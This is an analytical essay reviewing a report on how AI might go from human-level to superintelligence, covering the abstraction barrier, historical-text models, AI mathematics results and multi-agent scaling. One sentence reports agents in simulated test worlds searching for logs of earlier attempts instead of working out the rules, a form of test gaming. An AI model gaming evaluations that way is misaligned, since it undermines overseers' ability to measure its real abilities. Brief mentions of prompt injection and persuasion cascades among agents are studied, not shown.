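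Self-delusion is the error in the earlier two-door example, where a model treated its own guess as evidence. In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind traced it to records that leave out what the expert knew. For example, a mechanic smells leaking fuel and replaces the fuel pump, but the records mention only the replacement. A model trained on them may choose to replace the pump in a car with a dead battery, then treat its own choice as evidence that the pump was broken.

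To fix this, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and then have the expert show what they would have done at that point. The model's choices are then unrelated to the smell of fuel, so it learns that they are not evidence about the car.

The last of these faults is prompt injection, which Genewein's earlier work suggests may be unavoidable in even the best possible predictors. It looks to me like the hardest of the four to fix, but companies can limit the damage by restricting what an agent is allowed to do. Self-delusion looks the easiest to fix, because reinforcement learning already has models act and see the results. Genewein and colleagues report that all these faults have become somewhat milder in newer models, but leave open whether that will continue.

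### Do researchers agree that current methods fall short?

According to Genewein and colleagues, there is "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods can't reach AGI without new ingredients. A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence supports this. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

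That survey is old for this field. The respondents answered before GPT-5 came out, and the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 24 points since then. It is also unclear what they counted as a current approach. Someone thinking of larger pretraining runs could have answered "unlikely" and still expected reinforcement learning to succeed.

The consensus depends on the definition of AGI too. The best models of late 2026 plausibly meet the literal "median human" standard for computer work, and by that standard the consensus was wrong. It is easier to defend if an AGI has to learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does. This bottleneck is also an odd one to list in a report that starts from AGI. The table defines it as a failure to reach AGI with neural networks, but if AGI already exists, then either neural networks were enough or another method worked. The bottleneck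 that matters for superintelligence would be current methods reaching human level and then stalling.

Some well-known researchers are working on alternatives to language models. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta to start AMI, a company that builds world models. His preferred design predicts a compressed description of what happens next in a video, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning in place of human data. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs makes models of three-dimensional spaces. These approaches differ substantially from predicting text, but all three still depend on neural networks, and few people with large budgets seem to be looking for a replacement.

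### The abstraction barrier

Silver and LeCun both think AI needs to learn from something other than human writing. The abstraction barrier, a more radical version of that worry, is the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human concepts can't form new ones from raw data, and so are limited to ideas people already have.

The hypothesis grew out of a paper about consciousness by Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Lerchner argues that computation is a description someone applies to a physical process and doesn't exist in the process itself. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and the chip computes only because an engineer has decided that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low one as 0. In Lerchner's view, only an agent with experiences can divide the world into meaningful states like this. A computer would then only manipulate symbols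 that someone else had given a meaning. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), Lerchner states that these findings don't reflect the views of Google DeepMind.

Genewein and colleagues extend this from consciousness to ability. They suggest that current models are good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into words. AI might be scoring so well on benchmarks because it is mastering what people already know and can check. If so, it might not surpass human reasoning as fast as it caught up. They don't claim to know whether this is true. They also think that groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if the barrier stops each system at human level.

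The weakest step is extending the argument from consciousness to ability. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop, 2026) defends Lerchner's view of consciousness and traces much of it to earlier philosophers, including John Searle. In Searle's best-known thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but accepted that the answers could be as good as a native speaker's. Someone could accept that a computer understands nothing and still expect it to write down a new law of physics. Bishop ties consciousness to metabolism, which makes it even harder to see why a system without a metabolism couldn't find useful patterns in data.

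The LessWrong essay *Computation enables action* also rejects the original argument, on the grounds that there is "nothing magical about biological brains", even if nobody yet knows how they produce consciousness. Lerchner could reply that brains do more than compute, but someone would then have to identify what else they do and show that discovery depends on it.

There are also counterexamples, at least on a small scale. When AlexNet learned to recognise objects in photographs, its first layer came to detect edges, although nobody had programmed it to. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that they couldn't find in human play, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better on positions where those concepts applied. People had supplied the rules of chess, so this is a much smaller achievement than discovering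 gravity, but it shows that a neural network can form a useful concept that it didn't get from people.

Experiments that come closer to physics have had worse results. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes one by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. The model had learned something about orbits, but its implied law of gravity differed from one planetary system to the next, and each version was wrong. A commentary on what appears to be the same work, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, compares Kepler, whose laws described the planets' paths, with Newton, who explained them. Unlike Kepler's laws, Newton's law also covers tides and cannonballs.

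This network was trained only to predict orbits, and a collection of local rules was good enough for that, so I don't think the result shows that neural networks can't find such laws. Mullainathan proposes also judging models by how simple their theories are and how much they explain.

A more capable model can also run its own experiments. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, puts agents into simulated worlds whose hidden rules they have to work out. In early runs, some agents looked for logs of previous attempts instead.

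Even the best tests tend to leave out the hardest part of abstraction, which is choosing the variables. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) found that ten models hadn't mastered abstraction in school word problems and basic geometry, but its tests supplied the variables, so the models only had to find how they were related. To reach his second law, Newton also had to decide that mass and acceleration were quantities worth relating.

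### A model from before Newton

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contained only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

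This is surely right, but it would be equally true of a person. Newton published the law of gravity in 1687, and Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. In between, generations of scientists invented new mathematics and discovered how electricity and magnetism are connected, partly through experiments that nobody in 1680 could have done. If the model failed, it might be because it had no new observations, or because the task takes far more than one mind. It would be fairer to give the model the measurements Newton had and ask it for the next step, such as Newton's laws.

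The thought experiment raises a separate problem, which Genewein and colleagues call the embodied bottleneck. A new physical concept is useful only if it makes better predictions about the world, and checking those predictions takes time. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers used an eclipse in 1919 to confirm for the first time that the sun bends starlight as the theory predicts. He predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Even if an AI had thought of both ideas much faster, it would still have had to wait for the eclipse and the detector. Genewein and colleagues write that if progress towards superintelligence depends on such concepts, it might be no faster than empirical science, however fast computers become.

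Today's models know existing physics very well. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. After they repaired the questions, the best score was 94%. But Newpost's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στη φυσική* (2026) stresses that correct calculations aren't enough, because physicists still have to confirm a theory by experiment. Чанг (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a translation of a New York Times article, contrasts physics on this point with mathematics, where AI has already transformed parts of the field.

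The embodied bottleneck is real, but it probably slows some fields more than others. Laboratories can run many experiments in parallel, and a better theorist needs fewer of them. Some research groups already have AI plan experiments that robots carry out. Kepler found the laws of planetary motion in observations that Tycho Brahe had already made, and an AI could test many new ideas on the enormous stores of existing data from telescopes and particle colliders. But testing a drug against ageing may still require waiting to see its effects.

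### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a practical test close to the thought experiment. He would train a model only on text from before a certain year and see whether it could come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues quote a 2025 version in which the AI has the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Hassabis set the cut-off at 1911, according to 张.

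Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three levels of creativity to explain the purpose of testing whether an AI can rediscover relativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a good analogy does. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did with its surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. Transformative creativity changes the rules themselves, as relativity did. They place AI's achievements mostly at the first two levels and think that reaching the third may be the hallmark of an ASI. A model that rediscovered relativity would show that it is capable of transformative creativity, even though the idea would be new only to the model.

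The choice of cut-off year affects how much a model would have to discover for itself. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, on which general relativity rests. A model with a cut-off of 1900 would have to come up with both ideas, while one with a cut-off of 1911 could read about them.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, considers that idea the hardest part. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, and induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction invents an explanation for something puzzling, as when a doctor guesses at a disease that would account for strange symptoms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have worked out general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it couldn't have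 come up with the assumptions.

Einstein had little data to learn from when he developed general relativity. Newton's theory had one known anomaly, a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass. A system looking for errors to correct would have found almost none, but Einstein saw that the equal rate of fall needed an explanation.

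The history of special relativity supports Zahavy. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the substance through which light was thought to travel. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, many physicists still believed in the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to make it undetectable. Lorentz's later theory predicts the same measurements as Einstein's, so judging a model only by its predictions would not favor one theory over the other.

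But another clue didn't depend on new measurements. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A system that read both theories could notice that they conflict. Language models can already check ideas for consistency, so I think Zahavy goes too far in calling them "structurally incapable" of the jump. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests connecting them to world models that simulate physical situations, since Einstein relied heavily on imagining what someone in free fall would feel.

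### What happened when people tried it

Several groups have built language models trained on historical text. 张 reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900 and gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers only imitated the style of old physics books. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which already contains much of the leap that Zahavy describes.

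The best-known of these models is Talkie. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team also trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation, so that researchers can separate the effect of the old text from that of the model's size. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the machines Alan Turing described in 1936.

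It is difficult to keep later information out of a model trained on old text. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937. Such information can get in through modern introductions to old books, or through books that libraries have misdated. The chat version may also have picked up modern information from the modern language model that judged its answers during training.

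*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to check whether later text has leaked into a model's training data. The researchers measure how surprising a description of each event is to the model, then test the model with questions about the event. If no later text has leaked in, events after the model's cut-off date should be more surprising, and the model should fail to recall them. In the historical models they tested, surprise did rise around the cut-off dates. But a model could pass this check even if its training data included a modern summary of relativity, since a few stray pages would hardly change the average.

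The other difficulty is that the models are weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie scored about 20% on knowledge questions, compared with 98% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A model that knows so little about its own period is unlikely to overturn the period's physics. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's team hoped to collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like GPT-3.5. That is about a fifteenth of the text used for Llama 3.1, and GPT-3.5 was not capable of original physics either.

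So these failures are very weak evidence for the abstraction barrier. A model of Talkie's size trained only on modern text would also fail to produce a new theory of gravity. Researchers would learn much from a failure only if the historical model reasoned as well as today's best systems, and there may not be enough old text to train such a model with current methods. They could make up some of the shortfall with synthetic exercises in logic and mathematics, if they could keep later ideas out of the exercises.

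*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure. Developers would first submit their system's design and training method. A committee of experts would then choose a historical breakthrough, so that nobody could tailor the system to it, and supply a dataset containing only what people knew before the breakthrough. This would deal with the worst forms of cheating, but each attempt would require training a large model from scratch. Few laboratories would do that just to test whether a system can rediscover something already known.

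### Did AI invent new concepts in mathematics?

Mathematics offers evidence without the need to withhold known discoveries from a model's training data, because the answers to open problems aren't in any model's training data. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are also much more impressive than anything from the historical models.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions. It held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. Anthropic posted its own refutation, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

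In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of formulas, are different, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant and the permanent illustrate the difference. For a table of four numbers with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. They look almost the same, but there are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The proofs show that there are none for the permanent, as mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s.

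A proof found with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis that month, confirming a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, leaves some smaller part of the space in place, much as a spinning globe leaves the line through its poles in place. The answer is no, and *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that Claude's counterexample takes up only five pages.

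Genewein and colleagues finished their revision before the last of these results, and their examples of AI creativity are mostly older. The new results don't clearly belong any higher on Boden's scale, because people posed all four questions and had already defined the terms. Familiar ideas also seem to have been enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, since researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

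However, answering an old question can require a new concept. Mathematicians had spent centuries trying to work out which equations can be solved with a formula. To answer this, Évariste Galois needed the idea of a group, which is now basic to algebra and particle physics. One of the AI proofs might contain a similarly new idea, even though a person asked the question.

Computer proof checking doesn't settle whether AI systems need new methods to go beyond human ideas. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, and accepts any new concept defined in terms of existing ones. A group, for example, is a set with an operation that obeys a few rules. Even a revolutionary concept in mathematics is therefore in one sense a recombination of old ones, and an AI that can recombine concepts faces no absolute barrier to producing it. Galois's contribution was to pick out the concept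 of a group from endless possible definitions that lead nowhere.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It presents evidence from tasks resembling invented languages that language models generalise by meaning, but acknowledges that their training data always contains a comparable pattern if described abstractly enough. The same could be said of Einstein's ideas and the physics he had read.

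Experts' views on earlier results are mixed. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. But it had also combined ideas already in the literature, and Mullainathan didn't consider it a leap like Einstein's. Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026), in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, argue that AI is changing how people ask and explore questions without replacing their intuition. One of them, Thore Graepel, also worked on "From AGI to ASI". Their article appeared in June, before any of the four results from the autumn.

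In September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a stand-in for the understanding mathematicians want. Their objection is more about goals than ability, but it bears on Boden's third level, because people have to be able to learn a concept before it can change how they think.

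The best sign that a proof contains an important new concept is that mathematicians start using the concept on other problems. This can take a long time. Galois died in 1832, his work on groups appeared in print in 1846, and groups became a standard part of mathematics only decades later. In early December 2026, the oldest of the four AI results was less than two months old.

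## Could many human-level AIs together be superintelligent?

If individual AI systems stopped improving at about human level, developers could still run more of them, run them faster and have them work together. Much of Genewein and colleagues' case for superintelligence rests on this third path, because it needs neither a smarter model nor a new method. A large enough group would almost certainly do some things that no member could do alone. It is harder to say whether the group would be an ASI, because an ASI has to outperform tens of thousands of experts, who also divide up their work.

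### How many copies could developers run?

The June version's 100 million AGIs come from multiplying 1,000 copies by ten every year for five years, in step with effective compute. The result changes enormously with the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Copies after five years |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | About 10,000 |
| 4-fold | About 1 million |
| 10-fold | 100 million |
| 25-fold | 9.8 billion |

The fourfold rate is how fast Genewein and colleagues assume the cost of a fixed AI workload will fall, so it describes a company with a constant budget. The 1.6-fold rate is the earlier worst case for effective compute, in which spending stops growing and most algorithmic gains depend on scale. The 25-fold rate, which would produce more AGIs than there are people, is an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the November revision cites.

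All four rows assume developers use the whole increase to run copies of the same model. In practice they would use some of it for research and training larger models, which might cost more to run.

Developers could also use the extra compute to make each copy faster. If running one copy ten times as fast took no more compute than running ten copies, a 100,000-fold increase would be enough for 10 million copies that each run ten times as fast. But speed is harder to increase than the number of copies, because the time chips need to read from memory limits how quickly a model can produce each token. For example, a second data centre doubles the number of copies without making any of them faster.

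Genewein and colleagues find it hard to see how millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not count as an ASI.

### Would numbers alone be enough?

To win the paper's hypothetical contest, an ASI has to make more progress in one year than, say, 20,000 experts would in ten. In that year, 200,000 copies of a human-level AI working at human speed could put in as many hours as the experts, and a million copies could put in five times as many.

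Hours of work aren't enough, though, because a million systems at the level of the median person might never match the experts' best result. Developers could get around this by training one copy to expert level and then copying the expert. But they would have to do this in virtually every field, and by then the individual systems would already be well above the AGI threshold.

Time is a bigger problem. Some steps in a job have to wait for others, however many workers are available. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severely this limits the gain from adding processors. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from *N* equal workers as

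S(N) = N / (1 + σ × (N − 1))

where σ is the share of the job that has to happen in sequence. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies the law to AI agents. If σ is 5%, ten workers finish 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 workers 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 workers 19.6 times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed 20, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

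In the contest, the experts already get most of this gain. With σ at 5%, 20,000 experts work 19.98 times as fast as one expert, and a million equally able copies work 20.00 times as fast, so the copies would finish only about 0.1% sooner. To win by a factor of ten through numbers alone, they would need a job whose sequential share was below about one part in 225,000. On most jobs, each copy would therefore have to think much faster than a person.

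Amdahl's law assumes that a job and its sequential share are fixed, but people can change both. For example, far more programmers could work on the same program once they had tools that merged their changes automatically. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to estimate how quickly such methods improve, as well as how much research effort will be available. It still considers a technological explosion probable once machines do the research, but finds the usual evidence about its timing incomplete.

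### When is a group a single agent?

A million copies of an AI working on unrelated jobs would be a large workforce, but not obviously one system. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the idea of a group agent, from *Group Agency* (2011) by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List and Pettit define an agent as something that has beliefs and goals, and acts on those beliefs to pursue those goals. A company can meet this definition, but the passengers on a train usually don't meet it as a group.

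A group agent's beliefs can differ from those of its members. Suppose three AI agents must decide whether to release a software update, and all agree that they should if and only if it fixes a fault and is safe to install. One believes that it meets both conditions, another that it fixes the fault but isn't safe, and the third that it is safe but doesn't fix the fault. Two of them therefore believe that the update fixes the fault, two believe that it is safe, and two oppose releasing it. If the group adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. It can avoid this by voting only on the two factual questions and basing its decision on the results, but then it releases an update that two of its three members oppose.

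Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated company could be a group agent with its own beliefs and goals. Like a research institute, it might then solve problems too large for any single member. But if the company had its own goals, developers couldn't assume it would behave well just because its agents did. The paper lists steering such groups as an open problem.

### Central direction or a market?

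People usually organise large groups as hierarchies because nobody can talk to everyone. If each manager can supervise ten people, it takes six layers to direct a million workers, and information gets lost at every layer. An AI manager that could read a million tokens at once could take in 1,000-token reports from 1,000 subordinates, so two layers would be enough.

Genewein and colleagues go further and imagine an AGI chief executive that can, almost literally, talk to every employee. Such fast communication makes a hierarchy flatter but doesn't remove the need for one. A million reports of 1,000 tokens each add up to a billion tokens, a thousand times what the chief executive could read at once. It could share the reading among copies of itself, but the copies would then have to tell each other what they had learned, which brings back a layer of management.

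Central direction might still work better for AIs than for people, because copies of one agent can share a goal. Meulemans and colleagues designed a universal agent that cooperates with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents with different owners would have more reason to compete.

A market can coordinate agents without anyone reading all the reports. Suppose 500 research agents want to use the same robotic laboratory. Each bids what its experiment is worth to it, and the highest bidder gets the next slot. The other agents can see from the price how valuable the slot is without knowing anything about the winning experiment.

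In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, three of whom also worked on "From AGI to ASI", expect a large, unplanned economy of AI agents to emerge, closely connected to the human one. They warn that such an economy could worsen economic crises and inequality, and propose designing it deliberately, for example with auctions that distribute resources fairly. "From AGI to ASI" cites this paper and *Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi and colleagues, for the idea that agents following local incentives could together produce a higher intelligence.

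Markets are most useful when traders know different things. If a million traders are copies of one model, they may all misjudge evidence in the same way, and the price will reflect their shared mistake. Genewein and colleagues don't expect either central direction or markets to prevail everywhere, and ask in which situations each would arise.

### What can identical copies add?

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to people's ability to work in parallel and to specialise. Copies of an AI can also work in parallel, but how much a group of them can gain from specialising is an open question.

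Parallel work is most valuable when success is rare but easy to recognise. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding. With 20,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. With a million attempts it is over 99.99%, and a proof checker can pick out a correct proof. But if the model lacks an idea that the proof requires, and can't form it, every attempt will fail. Groups might therefore get past an abstraction barrier that makes new concepts rare, but not one that makes them impossible to form.

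When nobody can check the answers, a group can vote. If 11 agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Copies of one model have the same training, so their mistakes are probably closer to identical than to independent.

A similar problem, averaging numerical estimates, has a simple formula. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, *N* agents are worth N / (1 + ρ × (N − 1)) independent ones. This is Amdahl's law with correlation in place of the sequential share. At a correlation of 0.2, a million copies are worth no more than five independent estimators. A developer might gain more by adding a few different models than another million copies.

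Developers can make copies specialise without changing their parameters, by giving them different instructions and information. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, describes a swarm in which planners never write code and workers never plan. A single agent on a long job has to keep both the overall goal and the details in its context (the text it is working from), and tends to lose track of one or the other. Cursor believes this is why single agents drift off course. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* similarly argues that dividing a job among several agents lets a developer use more tokens than one model could handle well in a single context.

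If so, some of the benefit of specialising comes from a weakness in individual models. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination* describes how researchers at the University of British Columbia turned multi-agent systems into single agents with a set of skills. The single agents used 53.7% fewer tokens, took 49.5% less time and produced output of similar quality. As models get better at handling long contexts, dividing work among specialised agents in this way may become less useful.

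Developers can make copies specialise more deeply by training them further on different work. The LessWrong essay *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* predicts that systems derived from one model will collaborate better than people, because they can all use the same additional training and understand each other's text. A commenter objects that training a model for one task slightly harms its performance on others, so nobody could merge a million specialists into one model that kept all their skills. The commenter also questions the claim about mutual understanding, since people sometimes can't understand code they wrote themselves the night before.

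A company of AIs could keep its specialists separate, as a hospital does with its surgeons and pharmacists. But the more the specialists' parameters differ, the less directly they can share what they learn. Specialised AGIs would therefore gain some of the diversity of a human organisation but lose some of the advantages of being copies.

### How do results grow with the number of agents?

Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would predict how much better a group becomes as it grows. An early attempt was *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* by Chen Qian and colleagues (2024). They built networks, some with more than a thousand agents, in which some agents produced work and others criticised it before it moved on. As agents were added, quality rose slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. Irregular networks did better than regular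 ones. Because the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, the levelling off matters more now than the exact shape of the curve.

Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and elsewhere ran a more controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They tested 180 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping the tools and token budgets the same. They compared a single agent with groups whose agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both of the last two.

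The task mattered more than the number of agents. On financial analysis, where agents could study different parts of a question at once, a group with a coordinator performed 80.9% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of group performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Because the budget was fixed, agents that used more of it to communicate had less left to work on the problem.

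Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to help little, or do harm, once a single agent could already complete about 45% of a task set. This suggests that highly capable AGIs would gain little from working in groups on tasks they can often do alone. But an ASI would have to solve problems that no single AGI can solve. One agent's success rate on those problems is close to zero, so a group would have plenty of room to improve on it. The groups tested were also tiny compared with a million copies.

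In September 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a swarm gains from each additional agent. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since they ran at the same time, the swarm could in theory finish in about half the time.

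Ord's rule is that multiplying the number of agents by *N* is worth only as much as giving one agent *N*^λ times as many tokens. For a tenfold increase in agents, the gain is between threefold and fivefold, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists use the same parameter for human researchers and call the effect "stepping on toes", because people in a crowded field duplicate each other's work. The shortfall grows quickly with size:

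| Agents | Equivalent increase in one agent's tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3- to 5-fold |
| 10,000 | 81- to 625-fold |
| 1 million | 729- to 15,625-fold |

By this rule, a million agents would waste more than 98% of their tokens compared with one agent that worked for longer. But the single agent might need centuries to do what the million did in a month. And since today's models soon stop improving with more test-time compute, it might never achieve the same result.

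Ord's rule, unlike Amdahl's law, has no ceiling, so outnumbering the experts helps the copies much more. A million copies outnumber 20,000 experts by 50 to 1. If each copy were as good as an expert and the rule applied equally to both groups, the copies would have a roughly 6- to 15-fold advantage. That is around the tenfold advantage the definition requires, whereas Amdahl's law with a 5% sequential share gave an advantage of 0.1%. Ord's data come from far smaller swarms, so we can't tell from them which rule would hold at this size.

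Both could be right about different tasks. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) simulates a job as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of steps that are ready, a coordinator starts a new agent on one that is. If a job has 100 one-hour steps and the longest chain contains ten of them, no swarm can finish in under ten hours. Chai scores each run by the share of steps completed and by the most valuable step reached. More agents can quickly complete a wide range of easy steps, but if the most valuable step is at the end of a long chain, they can't start it until the earlier steps are finished.

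The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), accepts that swarms of agents add speed but doubts that they add much intelligence. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains from extra agents on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. Naam concedes that experimental data is limited and that new ways of dividing up problems could change the results.

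The best evidence against this view is one result, an AI-written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI posted the proof in September 2026. It shows that a smooth flow under an external force can break down in a finite time. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) puts OpenAI's swarm at about 10,000 agents. By Ord's rule, that many agents could do in one day what would take a single agent between 81 and 625 days. The result shows that a large swarm can contribute to a major discovery. But without a comparison with one agent given enough time, nobody can tell whether the swarm found something a single agent couldn't, or only found it sooner.

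### Coordination costs and false beliefs

Even small groups of AIs use a lot of computation to coordinate. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the multi-agent version of Claude Research, Anthropic's tool for investigating a question, used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. Some of those tokens went toward useful extra work, so communication doesn't account for the whole increase.

In larger groups, coordination can cost more than the extra workers contribute. Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, saw this happen in machines with several processors. Whenever one processor changed some data, it had to tell the others to discard their old copies, and these messages eventually jammed the connection they shared. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the formula Gunther later published:

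C(N) = N / (1 + σ × (N − 1) + κ × N × (N − 1))

The new term represents the effort of keeping every pair of workers up to date with each other. If σ is 5% and κ is 0.01%, output peaks at about 97 workers, who together do 14 times as much as one. A thousand workers do less than seven times as much as one. A million agents form about 500 billion pairs, so they couldn't all keep each other informed. A hierarchy or a market avoids most of these conversations, but each agent then works without knowing what most of the others have found.

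People supervising a swarm face a similar limit. Davenport doubts they could keep track of more than about ten agents, and would ban large swarms for that reason.

Good communication spreads errors as easily as discoveries. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while a coordinator that checked their work limited this to 4.4-fold. Genewein and colleagues also worry about persuasion cascades, in which agents adopt a claim because others have adopted it. They cite *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* by Abedini and colleagues (2026), which proposes a security framework for networks of agents.

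A simple model of opinion shows the danger of one stubborn agent in a group. Suppose 99 agents think a claim is 10% likely, and one insists that it is certain. In each round, every agent except the stubborn one moves to the average of the whole group. After one round the 99 are at 10.9%. After 69 rounds they are at about 55%, and they keep moving toward certainty, although nobody has produced any evidence. Software agents could have that many discussions in minutes, while people might take months.

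The remedy in this model is for agents to keep some trust in their own evidence. If each agent weights its original estimate and the group's average equally, the 99 settle at about 10.9%. But they would resist a lone agent just as firmly if it were right. A research group needs members who can be persuaded by good arguments and not by repetition, which depends on how well each member reasons.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) uses problems like these to challenge the whole analogy with human society. Its author finds it hollow to argue that AI agents will become collectively superintelligent because people are collectively intelligent, since groups of people can also be collectively stupid. This is a fair objection to assuming that groups of agents will succeed, but it doesn't show that they must fail. People have built laboratories, courts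 and markets that often work well despite the same weaknesses.

### AGI as a society of agents

Genewein and colleagues assume that individual AGIs come first and then form groups. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton, with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, suggests that AGI itself may arrive as a society of agents. Eric Drexler made a related proposal in 2019, in which general abilities come from a large collection of specialised AI services rather than one system that can do everything.

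This seems plausible if AGI means matching a person's range of abilities. Together, one agent that can only code and another that can only negotiate could cover both jobs, and an employer might not care that neither was general. The idea is less convincing for work that needs both skills at once, such as agreeing with a client on what a program should do, because the agents would have to explain to each other things that one person would already know.

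If Bratton and colleagues are right, the third path has already begun, and tests that give each task to a single agent could miss AGI when it arrives. A company could check by giving the same work and an equal budget to its best single agent and to a mixed group of agents, then seeing whether the group can finish jobs that the single agent couldn't finish on any budget.

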